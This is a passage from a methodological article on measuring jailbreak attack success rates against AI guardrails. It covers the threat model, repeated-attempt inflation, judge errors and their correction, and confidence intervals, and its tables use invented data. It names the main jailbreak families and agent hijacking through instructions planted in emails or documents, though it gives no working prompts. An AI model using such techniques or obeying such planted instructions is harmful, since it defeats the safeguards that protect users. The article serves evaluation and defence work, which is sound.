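# Statistical analysis of red-team results: comparing how often attack techniques bypass AI guardrails

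## What red-team data consist of

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out whether an attacker can make it behave in ways it should not. The name comes from war games. In Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there into computer security, where the US National Security Agency had red teams assess classified systems in the 1980s, and then into AI. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

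Most of these attacks target the model's guardrails, the safeguards meant to stop harmful output. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, sorts guardrails by when they act. Some filter the user's input before it reaches the model. Others are safety instructions in the system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation. Further training can make the model itself more likely to refuse, other controls intervene while the model generates its response, and output filters check the finished text. A commercial chatbot may use several of these at once. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a response its guardrails should have blocked.

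Xu and colleagues also formalize the procedure. The attacker starts with a harmful request *P* that the model *M* would normally refuse, applies a transformation *T*, and receives the response *R* = *M*(*T*(*P*)). A judge compares *R* with *P* and returns true or false. The judge sees *P* but not *T*(*P*), because the transformation may have made the intent unrecognizable. *P* is the goal, *T* is the attack technique, and one pass is an attempt, though some studies count a whole conversation as one attempt.

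### From examples to rates

Red teams originally produced examples. One transcript in which a model gives dangerous instructions shows that the failure is possible, and a developer can start fixing it without knowing how common it is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how red teaming has since moved from this qualitative use towards quantitative measurement. An early sign of the change was *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which released a dataset of 38,961 attacks, with attackers' ratings of their own success from 0 to 4.

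Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* discusses using language models to generate attacks on other models, to complement manual testing. Researchers now routinely use models to judge the responses as well, so a team can run thousands of attempts without a person reading any of them. Chouldechova and colleagues remark that this automation makes red teaming harder to distinguish from ordinary benchmarking.

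Red-team studies usually report an attack success rate (ASR), which is either the share of goals or the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. The difference is easiest to see in the rows of the data.

### One row per attempt

Suppose a team tests two models with two goals, getting a phishing email and getting a false news story about a real person. For each goal on each model, the team makes one plain request, two attempts using role-play, and one using translation into another language. The results below are invented.

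| Row | Goal | Risk category | Technique | Model and version | Guardrails on | Attempt | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing email | Fraud | None | X 1.0 | Refusal training | 1 | Safe |
| 2 | Phishing email | Fraud | Role-play | X 1.0 | Refusal training | 1 | Safe |
| 3 | Phishing email | Fraud | Role-play | X 1.0 | Refusal training | 2 | Harmful |
| 4 | Phishing email | Fraud | Translation | X 1.0 | Refusal training | 1 | Safe |
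| 5 | False story | Defamation | None | X 1.0 | Refusal training | 1 | Harmful |
| 6 | False story | Defamation | Role-play | X 1.0 | Refusal training | 1 | Harmful |
| 7 | False story | Defamation | Role-play | X 1.0 | Refusal training | 2 | Harmful |
| 8 | False story | Defamation | Translation | X 1.0 | Refusal training | 1 | Harmful |
| 9 | Phishing email | Fraud | None | Y 2.3 | Refusal training, output filter | 1 | Safe |
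| 10 | Phishing email | Fraud | Role-play | Y 2.3 | Refusal training, output filter | 1 | Safe |
| 11 | Phishing email | Fraud | Role-play | Y 2.3 | Refusal training, output filter | 2 | Safe |
| 12 | Phishing email | Fraud | Translation | Y 2.3 | Refusal training, output filter | 1 | Harmful |
| 13 | False story | Defamation | None | Y 2.3 | Refusal training, output filter | 1 | Safe |
| 14 | False story | Defamation | Role-play | Y 2.3 | Refusal training, output filter | 1 | Harmful |
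| 15 | False story | Defamation | Role-play | Y 2.3 | Refusal training, output filter | 2 | Safe |
| 16 | False story | Defamation | Translation | Y 2.3 | Refusal training, output filter | 1 | Safe |

Four rows use no technique, which leaves twelve attacks. Six of them succeeded, so the ASR per attempt is 50%. The ASR per goal is four out of four, or 100%, because each goal succeeded at least once under attack on each model. Anyone who reports an ASR has to say which one it is.

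Grouping the same rows by model gives four successes in six attacks on X (67%) and two in six on Y (33%). Grouping them by technique gives four in eight for role-play and two in four for translation (both 50%).

Three further rates are shares of goals. Each goal counts once per model, so the denominator here is four. The baseline rate is the share of goals that the model answers harmfully when asked plainly, with no technique. Only row 5 shows such an answer, so the baseline rate is 25%. The one-shot rate is the share that succeed on a single attempt. On the first try, role-play and translation both reach 50%. The best-of-K rate is the share for which at least one of K attempts succeeds. Role-play's best-of-2 rate is 75%, so it appears to lead translation, but only because the team tried it twice. Some papers call a best-of-K rate "Top-1", but Chouldechova and colleagues found that label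 used for several different calculations.

The baseline also affects the comparison between models. Model X wrote the false story when the team simply asked for it, so the three later successes on that goal (rows 6 to 8) may not be due to any technique. Both models refused to write the phishing email when asked plainly, and one attack in three succeeded against each, so X appears weaker than Y under attack only because of the false story.

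Sixteen rows are far too few to support any of this, and even a rate from thousands of rows is only an estimate of a wider quantity. Real data use the same layout with extra columns. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test by an industry and academic consortium, records decoding settings (which control how random a response is), prompt templates, software versions and execution dates.

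The columns for version and guardrails need particular care because one model name can cover different test targets, as in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on its own servers. It cautions that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results. For the American models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, CAISI measured capabilities with system-level safeguards off and measured safeguards with them on, in the configuration the public gets. An analyst who pooled the rows by model name alone would mix these two configurations.

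An analyst can seldom undo such mixing from the final percentages alone. Chouldechova and colleagues report that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. They ran new experiments because the logs they could obtain were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

### Hazards and techniques

The table has separate columns for the risk category and the technique. Maple and colleagues insist on the same separation. They define a hazard as the kind of harm at stake, such as violent crime or a privacy violation, and an attack as the mechanism someone uses to bring it about. Any technique can be used with any hazard. Their benchmark has 264 goals, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories, and they put each goal to the models first plainly and then in transformed versions. If a team instead tried role-play mostly on defamation and translation mostly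 on weapons, the bypass rates for the two techniques would partly reflect how readily models refuse requests about each subject.

Hundreds of named techniques and variants exist, but most belong to a handful of families:

- Role-play and templates: the attacker wraps the request in a fictional scene, a persona or a ready-made prompt.
- Encoding or translation: the attacker puts the request into a cipher, an odd text format or another language.
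- Persuasion: the attacker presents the request as legitimate or routine, using the kinds of appeal that work on people.
- Automated search: a program, often another language model, generates and revises attacks, keeping whatever gets closer to the goal.
- Multi-turn escalation: the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards the goal over several turns.

Researchers classify attacks differently. Xu and colleagues use seven types and assign each attack to one by its dominant mechanism. They classify a well-known persona attack as a human-designed strategy and use "template" only for attacks that mutate a set of complete prompts. Maple and colleagues use eight categories, one of which combines role-play with templates. A success rate for "template attacks" would therefore cover different attacks in the two schemes, and anyone pooling the data would first have to reclassify the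 individual attacks.

Attack techniques can also be fixed or adaptive. The team writes fixed attacks in advance and sends them unchanged to every model, while adaptive attacks change in response to what the target model does. CAISI used both to test agent hijacking, a related kind of attack in which someone plants instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model is handling for its user. The fixed set consisted of 31 public attacks, from which CAISI picked the most effective for each model. None of the 31 hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran an automated search that tailored attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these attacks for more rounds than the other open-weight models but for fewer than the closed American ones.

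A fixed set of attacks makes models easier to compare because each one faces the same test, but it stops being informative once models have learned to resist those attacks. NIST, the US standards institute to which CAISI belongs, regards growing robustness to known static attacks as a key challenge for benchmarking. Adaptive attacks avoid that problem, but they differ from model to model, so the bypass rate depends on the attacker's skill and budget as well as on the model.

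### Who decides that an attack worked

The last column of the table records a judge's decision, although it looks like a fact. The crudest judge is a keyword rule, a short program that searches the response for stock phrases of refusal and counts a success when it finds none. It takes very little computing, but it will count a rambling or useless answer as a successful attack. The judge can also be a trained classifier, which is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort responses into harmful and safe. A general language model can do the same job from written instructions, or a human can read the responses.

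Maple and colleagues combine the last two. Their chain of language models first checks for refusal, then decodes any text in a cipher or unusual format, and then gives two scores from 0 to 2. One score measures how far the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other measures how much practical help it provides. For most hazards, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation. They calibrated the models using 859 human-labelled responses. Nine reviewers independently labelled the first 40, and a single reviewer labelled each of the rest.

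Studies that use the same kind of judge can still differ in what they count as success. According to Maple and colleagues, the field has no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count any response that does not explicitly refuse, others require a substantive attempt to answer, and others require a response that fulfils the harmful goal. The choice can change the result considerably. When CAISI put malicious cyber requests to GLM-5.2, it scored compliance and, separately, how much relevant detail the response contained. The most effective public jailbreak tended to reduce the detail, which a judge that checked only for refusals would miss.

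### What people want the rates to show

People mostly collect these data to claim that one technique works better than another, that one model is weaker than another, or that safeguards have improved.

Claims about techniques usually come from researchers presenting a new attack, but they also have practical uses. To build their benchmark, Maple and colleagues tested several configurations of each attack on three models and kept the ones with the highest success rates. A developer with limited time might use a similar ranking to decide which attacks to defend against first.

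Comparisons of models reach a wider audience. In September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the most secure model tested from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models. The US Commerce Secretary said in the announcement that the evaluation as a whole, which also covered performance and cost, showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The announcement does not name the technique or give the number of attempts per request or the baseline rate. These details are unlikely to explain away a gap of 86 points, but a company choosing a supplier would want them. Maple and colleagues foresee jailbreak benchmarks being used for procurement, release gating (deciding whether a model is safe enough to launch)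 and reporting to regulators.

Claims that guardrails have improved matter most directly for decisions about release and regulation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers what the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes as two years of government-led testing. AISI found that experts needed 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a rise from minutes to several hours "between model generations" and a "roughly 40-fold improvement", without mentioning that the figure came from two models and one kind of misuse. The figure measures effort, so it cannot be compared with a success rate. AISI found universal jailbreaks,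 which are single attacks that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested.

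## What an attack success rate estimates

A team that reports a 65% success rate for its new attack technique, against 40% for an older one, usually wants to claim that the new technique is better. But the percentages describe only the goals the team tried. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a clinical trial in which researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to standard care. Three years later, 65% of the patients on the new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of the others. These figures are facts about the trial, but the claim that the treatment would also help other patients is an inference from a sample to a population. Statisticians call the survival rate in that population the estimand, and the rate in the trial is an estimate of it. Calling the treatment superior also assumes that three-year survival is what matters, when side effects or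 cost might count too.

Claims about attack techniques and model safety rest on the same kind of inference, and Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make that inference sound. The estimands must be comparable ("conceptual coherence"), and each rate must measure its own estimand accurately ("measurement validity"). A trial that compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival under standard care would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled. A trial with comparable estimands would still fail the second if, for example, the hospital missed more deaths in one group than in the other. Confidence intervals fix neither problem, because they only describe how much a rate would vary from sample to sample.

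In an earlier workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers generally should not compare ASRs across time, settings or systems. The later paper takes a milder position and sets out when they can.

### The threat model

To compare estimands, someone has to write them down. Chouldechova and colleagues borrow the idea of a threat model from computer security and give it three parts:

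- Success criteria: a rule that settles, for any goal and any response, whether the response counts as harmful. One can picture an expert ruling on each response against a written policy.
- A distribution of goals: the population of harmful requests that the test goals represent, such as the harmful requests that real users send to a deployed chatbot.
- Attack conditions: what the attacker knows, can change and can spend, including whether the attacker develops the attack on the target model or on a different one.

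Together, the goal distribution, the conditions and the success criteria define the estimand, which is the attack success probability. This is the chance that a goal drawn from the distribution succeeds under those conditions and by those criteria. A study approximates the success criteria with a judge and the distribution with a finite list of goals, and either approximation can be poor.

A definition of harm can be precise without being sensible. For example, a team could define harm as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly. Most jailbreak studies treat refusal as safe and compliance as unsafe. This is far more reasonable, but researchers increasingly question it.

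Requiring everyone to run the same test doesn't help either. If a developer trains the next version of a model on a benchmark's questions, the same benchmark will no longer measure the same thing. A team measuring toxic speech in Canada would need different tests in English and French, but could still compare the results if both tests used the same definition of toxic speech.

The threat model also has to specify how to combine the results of several attempts at a goal into one result. Suppose a team has three prompt templates, and each one succeeds on a different third of the goals. If a goal counts whenever any template works on it, the ASR is 100%. If the team calculates a rate for each template and reports the highest, the ASR is 33%. Papers have called both rates "Top-1". If the team also picked the best template using the same goals it reports results for, some of that template's lead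 may be luck that would disappear on new goals.

Some studies instead measure how reliably an attack succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) defines an ASR that depends on how many repeat runs an attack must succeed in, and warns that the figure can drop sharply as that number rises from one to ten. An attack that works nine times in ten has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, but a practically 100% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that, because most techniques have adjustable parts, an ASR for one version of a technique is incomplete without the spread across the other versions.

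### What repetition does to the rate

The number of attempts deserves its own treatment because its effect is so large. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt at a goal succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^K

For a goal that succeeds once in a hundred attempts (*p* = 0.01), this gives:

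| Attempts (*K*) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 90 | 60% |
| 392 | 98% |

The attack is equally effective per attempt in every row.

The last row comes from the main case that Chouldechova and colleagues examine. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced generation exploitation, a technique that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the decoding settings. They tested it on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and compared it with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated search that adds a string of characters to the request and keeps adjusting that string. They reported an ASR of 0.89 for their technique and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

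The published figures do not establish which technique is stronger, because they measure different things. For generation exploitation, the researchers collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. For GCG, they ran the search for 500 steps and collected a single response to the final prompt. The 0.89 for generation exploitation is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 for GCG is a one-shot rate. Comparing them is like comparing a two-year survival rate with a three-year one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have counted GCG as successful if it succeeded at any of 392 of its 500 steps.

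A best-of-392 rate is a legitimate quantity, since real attackers can try again, but it is not directly comparable to a one-shot rate. *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, by the software company Promptfoo, gives a formula for estimating the per-attempt rate from the success rate over *K* attempts, *p* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/K). The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard, but in practice attacks succeed often on some goals and almost never on others. It turns 0.89 over 392 attempts into about 0.6% per attempt, which is much too low here, since about 20% of single responses succeeded when Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment.

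Their repeat of the experiment also tested whether the decoding settings caused the high rate. They took 49 responses to each of 100 goals under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (higher temperatures make responses more random), but the best-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. At higher temperatures, many goals became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more of the goals that had practically never succeeded gained a small chance. The average hardly changed, but 49 attempts were enough to turn many of those small chances into successes. The pattern was less clear on the smaller 7B model because its one-shot rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

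### Asking plainly, fifty times

If repetition can raise the success rate this much, a complicated technique that gets many attempts should have to beat plain repetition before anyone calls it effective. Chouldechova and colleagues made this comparison using the goals from *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compared 17 attack techniques on nine models. *JailbreakRadar* allowed the techniques that revise their prompts up to 50 revisions per goal, but its baseline was one plain request and one response. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the most effective technique reached a success rate of 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6.

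Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 goals to the same model without any attack technique, sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature, and counted a goal as a success if any of its responses succeeded. The success rate was 0.83. They caution that this is not directly comparable to the 0.88 because they used a different judge, although they expected the two judges to agree on most responses.

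The decoding settings differed too. Chu and colleagues took the single most likely response to each attack prompt, whereas the re-run relied on random sampling. An attacker who can only type into a chat window may be unable to raise the temperature, and Chu and colleagues classify generation exploitation as needing more than black-box access. The result is therefore good evidence that the published baseline was too weak, but weaker evidence that the best technique adds nothing.

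Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, have since run a similar test without raising the temperature above their software's default. They put 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request, 50% of the requests succeeded at least once according to the strictest of their three judges, and about 42% did according to an informal reading by hand. The effect therefore also occurs at ordinary settings, though at a lower rate and on a different set of goals. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a matched baseline, in which the plain request gets as many responses per goal as the attack.

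### When the judge is wrong

Even with matched attempts, an ASR measures how often the judge labels an attempt successful, and the judge can be wrong. Two rates describe its accuracy. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful.

Write *a* for the true success rate. A fraction *a* of responses are harmful, and the judge catches TPR × *a* of them. The remaining 1 − *a* are harmless, and the judge wrongly adds FPR × (1 − *a*). The ASR that a study should expect to observe is the sum:

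expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to construct a case where two equally safe models look different. Both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. On model A, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16. Out of 100 responses, it therefore flags 38 of the 50 harmful ones and 8 of the 50 harmless ones, for an ASR of 0.46. On model B, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so it flags 45 harmful responses and 15 harmless ones, for an ASR of 0.60. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each model, so overall accuracy doesn't reveal that the errors are mostly missed harmful responses on A and mostly flagged harmless ones on B.

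The numbers are invented, but several studies have found errors of this kind. The developers of one attack noticed that their judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Other researchers have found that model judges favour their own outputs. Attack techniques can also skew the errors. Some add strings of nonsense to confuse the target, and a judge may mistake the confused responses for successes. Huang and colleagues had to filter out responses made up entirely of control markers because their judge was counting them as harmful.

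*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on text produced by attacks and found that their accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack technique and target model. A judge that does well on ordinary harmful text may do much worse on the strange text that attacks produce.

Repeated attempts make false positives worse. If a judge wrongly marks a harmless response as a success with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, it will mark at least one of *K* harmless responses as a success with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, with 50 attempts per goal, a judge that errs on 1% of failed attempts would count about 39.5% of goals as achieved even if every attempt had failed. Some of the 0.83 from plain repetition could have arisen this way, especially since high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text. Nguyen and colleagues found such text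 in their own repeated samples, which is one reason to take their lower figures seriously.

### Correcting the rate

If the two error rates are known, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rate:

*a* = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the observed ASR is 0.30, the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 0.1. Then *a* = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

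To use the formula, a team needs a calibration set, which is a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. The judge must do better than random guessing, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes as TPR > FPR. Its error rates must also be the same in the calibration set as in the red-team data. The formula applies to individual responses, so a team correcting a best-of-*K* rate would have to measure how often the judge is wrong about whole goals.

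Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculated in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that with a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.3 and an observed rate of 0.30, a team would need about 200 human labels to get an interval narrower than 0.1 for the corrected rate, even if the judge had scored an unlimited number of responses. The corrected rate here is zero, because false positives alone could account for everything the judge flagged.

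A team with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and use the labels directly. Lee and colleagues compared these options and found that the correction is more precise only when the judge is accurate enough. By their formula, a judge equally accurate on both kinds of response needs about 85% accuracy when the true rate is 50%, and about 96% when the true rate is 5%. Red teams often test models that rarely fail, and these require the most accurate judges. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges. None was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two model responses, and one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

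Prediction-powered inference is a newer alternative that takes the judge's rate on the new data and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the calibration set. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a refined version called PPI++ uses the labels more efficiently than the Rogan–Gladen correction. But Lee and colleagues show that the basic method gives the wrong rate if the calibration set has a different success rate from the new data. For example, if half the calibration responses are harmful, the earlier judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 also flags half of them, because its errors cancel out. The average difference is then zero, so the method leaves the observed 0.30 unchanged, while the Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 0.25. A red team may well create this mismatch by filling its calibration set with successful attacks,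 which are otherwise scarce.

The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies errors in the observed rate when that difference is small. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 1.25 points when the difference is 0.8 and by five points when it is 0.2. The corrected rate can also be negative when the observed rate is low. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that PPI++ performs better with weak judges, but he advises treating every estimate from such a judge with more caution.

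His main concern is teams that measure a judge's errors once and apply them to every model. For models A and B above, averaging the judge's error rates gives a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. Correcting with those averages changes A's success rate from 0.46 to 0.38 and B's from 0.60 to 0.62. This widens the gap from 14 points to 23, when the true gap is zero. Correcting with each model's own error rates gives 0.5 for both.

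Fiedler found a real case of this on a test of academic knowledge, where one judge's TPR minus FPR on biology questions was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In his biology comparisons, using the same error rates for different models could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The safe procedure is to label a calibration sample for every model and, by the same logic, for every technique, but this removes much of the saving from using an automated judge.

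When a judge reports no successes, either all the attacks failed or the judge missed the ones that worked. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, concludes that a judge rate of 0% does not limit how high the true rate could be unless people have independently checked some of the responses.

### Whether the goals are harmful

An attack success rate can mislead if the goals are not harmful, even when the attempts and the judge are faultless. Psychologists and education researchers call this a question of content validity, which is whether the items on a test represent what the test is supposed to measure.

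Chu and colleagues based their 160 questions, ten in each of 16 categories, on the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Two people checked that each question violated the policy for its category. Yet models answered many of these questions when asked plainly. Chouldechova and colleagues cite baseline rates from 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 on Vicuna 7B, with rates of 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories, including adult content. Either the models had hardly any guardrails or many of the questions did not call for a refusal. In the adult content category, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions that asked for tips on using dating apps and how adult websites charge subscribers.

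They then compared each of the ten questions on political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for one question, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. Many of the questions asked whether the model *could* produce campaign material, without naming a candidate, a campaign or an audience. The policy did not prohibit a model from replying that it could help and requesting details. Llama 3 refused the one question they judged a clear violation.

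Chu and colleagues reported ASRs above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and treated them as a failure to enforce an explicit ban. The audit covers only this category and depends on one interpretation of a policy that used words like "facilitate". Other readers might classify some of the borderline cases differently, but the original conclusion would hold only if they reclassified nearly all of them.

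Harmless goals also make the differences between models look smaller. Suppose 30 of 100 goals are harmless and every model complies with them. A model that complies with 10% of the harmful goals will score 37%, and one that complies with 20% will score 44%, which looks only slightly worse even though the second model is twice as vulnerable.

Attack techniques can even appear to reduce harm. Chu and colleagues found that three ready-made persona prompts and three attacks based on encoding or translation scored between 0.06 and 0.20 on Llama 2, all below the 0.31 baseline for asking plainly. This is probably because the model answers innocent questions it recognises, but refuses or misunderstands them when they are wrapped in a familiar jailbreak or a cipher.

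For similar reasons, a higher ASR for one risk category than for another may only reflect easier questions. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing the categories would make sense if the questions in each were a sample of what users actually ask, because the rates would then describe how often the model misbehaves in use.

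### When none of this is necessary

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red teaming that produces measurements for comparison. A red team that only wants to prove that a failure exists, or to discover unanticipated kinds of failure, does not need a distribution of goals, a matched baseline or a correction for the judge's average errors. It still has to decide what counts as harmful and check that the response meets that standard.

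## Uncertainty and regression models for pooled results

Even with a perfect judge and a well-chosen list of goals, a measured success rate has sampling error because a red team makes a limited number of attempts. A second batch of the same kind would give a somewhat different rate. A confidence interval shows how far off the observed rate could plausibly be. If a team repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true rate.

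### One success rate

When evaluations of language models have error bars at all, these usually come from the central limit theorem, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, observe. The theorem says that averages of large samples follow a normal distribution, which gives the familiar interval

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of attempts. Suppose a technique succeeds in 2 attempts out of 50. The rate is 4% and the margin is 5.4 points, so the interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, although a rate below zero is impossible. With no successes the result is worse. The margin shrinks to nothing, as if 50 failures had proved that the attack never works. The same thing happens at 100%.

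The formula fails because it estimates both the rate and the noise from the observed rate, so a chance run of failures makes both look small. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, 95% normal intervals from 100 observations contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, works the other way round. It considers every possible true rate, calculates the noise that this rate would produce, and keeps the rates that are compatible with the result. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

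[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 2 successes in 50, this gives an interval of 1.1% to 13.5%. The interval rightly extends further above the observed 4% than below it, because the true rate cannot be less than 0%.

When all *n* attempts fail, a simpler calculation gives an upper 95% bound on the success rate *p*. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of *n* failures, to 5% and solving for *p* gives a bound of about 3/*n*. Fifty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 6%, and a team needs 3,000 failures to lower the bound to 0.1%. The Wilson interval gives 7.1% for 50 failures because it splits its 5% error between the two ends. The 3/*n* bound applies only to further attempts of the same kind and assumes that the attempts are independent.

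### Twenty attempts at each goal

Red-team attempts are seldom independent, because a team is more likely to try 50 goals 20 times each than 1,000 goals once each. A model that has refused a request 19 times will probably refuse it again, and one that has written a phishing email will probably write another, so the twentieth attempt at a goal adds little information.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, *r*, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between goals. If *r* is 0, two attempts at the same goal are no more alike than attempts at different goals. If *r* is 1, every attempt at a goal ends the same way. With *m* attempts per goal, the variance of the overall rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

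design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

For example, a test with 50 goals, 20 attempts per goal, a 20% success rate and an *r* of 0.3 has a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Its 1,000 attempts therefore carry as much information as 1,000/6.7, or about 149, independent ones. The normal formula with *n* = 1,000 gives a margin of error of 2.5 points. Multiplying that by √6.7 gives the correct margin, 6.4 points.

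More attempts at the same goals barely help. Making 100 attempts per goal would take the team five times the work but raise the effective number only from 149 to 163, and no number of attempts could raise it past 167 (50/0.3). Doubling the number of goals would double the effective number to 298. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a similar case where success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A second attempt per question cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited attempts would cut it by only two-thirds. He advises averaging the attempts at each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

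The right margin depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which announced the institute's report AI 800-3 in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the listed questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the larger population of similar questions). In the example above, the margin for these particular 50 goals is only about 2.1 points, because the choice of goals adds no uncertainty. The wider margin of 6.4 points applies to claims about harmful requests of this kind in general. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

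If all 1,000 attempts fail, *r* cannot be estimated because the outcomes don't vary. The upper bound on the success rate could be 3/1,000 (0.3%) if the attempts were independent, or 3/50 (6%) if each of the 50 goals amounted to a single observation. An *r* of 0.3 from an earlier study would put the bound near 2%.

Goals can also resemble each other, for instance when a team writes ten variants of one request. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the design effect on mathematics and coding benchmarks. On school mathematics problems built from templates, *r* was about 0.74. Scores from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. On coding tasks grouped by software repository,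 *r* was only about 0.04. Because *r* varies this much, the invented value of 0.3 in the example above should be checked on red-team data before anyone uses it.

Qiu also tested the cluster bootstrap, a common remedy that resamples whole groups from the data many times and measures how much the rate varies. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the target 85% of the time. With coding tasks from a single repository, they never contained it, because there was only one group to resample. Widening ordinary intervals with an *r* estimated from earlier results restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores. For the equivalent of a best-of-16 rate, the same correction gave only 76% coverage in the hardest case.

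A red team with unrelated goals can avoid that difficulty by using a best-of-*K* rate, which has one outcome per goal. With 50 goals, *n* = 50 in the Wilson formula, however many attempts the team made.

### Two models, the same goals

Repetition makes intervals wider than they first appear, but giving two models the same goals can make a comparison sharper. Suppose a team tries 100 goals once each on models X and Y, with these invented results:

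| | Succeeded on Y | Failed on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on X | 18 | 12 |
| Failed on X | 2 | 68 |

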